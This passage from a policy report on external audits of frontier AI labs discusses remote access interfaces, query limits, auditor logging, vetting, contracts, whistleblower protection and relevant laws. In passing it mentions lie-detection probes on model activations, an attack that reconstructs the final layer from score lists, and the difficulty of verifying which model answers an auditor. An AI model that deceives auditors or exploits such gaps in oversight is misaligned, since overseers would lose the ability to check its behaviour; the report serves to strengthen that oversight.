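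**Remote interfaces.** Auditors can request activations or run fine-tuning jobs through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Fine-tuning should run on a disposable copy, so that neither the auditor nor someone with a stolen password can alter the released model. But the auditor can't be sure which model is answering, as in Goyal and colleagues' manipulation task. Signed hardware reports can help verify the model's identity.

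The interface can also send less data. In the lie-detection experiment, the probes used activations that the researchers had averaged over each reply and compressed to 256 numbers per layer. A developer could do this on its own servers and send only the result. That should make copying harder, though the researchers did it to keep the probes small and didn't test it as a defence.

Limiting the number of queries an auditor can run slows down copying of the model, but it also makes rare faults harder to find. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 queries, an auditor needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. With a limit of 5,000, the chance is 39%.

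The limit may not even stop the attack on the final layer. A model computes a new list of scores for every token it writes, so an auditor who receives full lists could collect 8,000 of them from a few long answers. A tight limit on full score lists and a generous one on ordinary text would be better.

Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically and reach only what the auditor's task requires. This limits what a stolen password exposes. But an auditor who finds an odd result in one run has to request access to investigate it in another, which reveals to the company where they are looking.

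**Logging the auditor's actions.** A record of every file the auditor opened helps the company trace a leak and discourages careless handling. It also shows the company what the auditor suspects. Someone with something to hide could use it to prepare an explanation or clean up records that the auditor hasn't reached. To prevent this, the company could encrypt the log and give an outside party a share of the key, so that nobody opens it unless there is evidence of a leak. Reuters reports that the companies have also discussed having employees watch embedded teams as they work, which would reveal an auditor's suspicions immediately.

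**Vetting and conflict rules.** Background checks reduce the risk of admitting a spy or a thief, but a company that runs the checks itself can use them to choose its examiners. Another measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This makes sense for individuals, who can't forget what they have read. If the rule applied to whole organisations, METR, which now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, would have to leave one of them. Few organisations have the skills to replace it, and comparing companies would become harder.

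**Contracts and approved contacts.** A non-disclosure agreement lets a company sue an auditor who leaks, which deters a professional firm more than it deters a spy. Some contracts also limit whom auditors may speak to. Apollo's team, for example, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them but isn't on OpenAI's approved list. This reduces accidental disclosure, but an employee is unlikely to report a falsified log if the company has to be involved.

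Employees may have reason to be cautious about talking to auditors. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A confidential channel to the auditor, with written protection against retaliation, would help. The company could still forbid staff to send weights or data through it.

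### The legal position

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and the European Commission can demand access to a model to run its own evaluation. The Act's rule on automatic logs applies to high-risk systems and mainly covers their operation, not their training.

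A code of practice adds some detail for companies that sign it. It calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators and at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't define "appropriate". In their reading, black-box access with minimal information could meet the code's lowest standard, so a company might comply without showing an evaluator any of its training record.

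California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger this duty, because the law defines such incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. As introduced in 2025, another California bill, AB 1405, would require some auditors to enrol with a state agency.

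Federal policy on outside audits relies on companies' promises. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would legally require audits of frontier AI companies, but it was still a proposal in late November.
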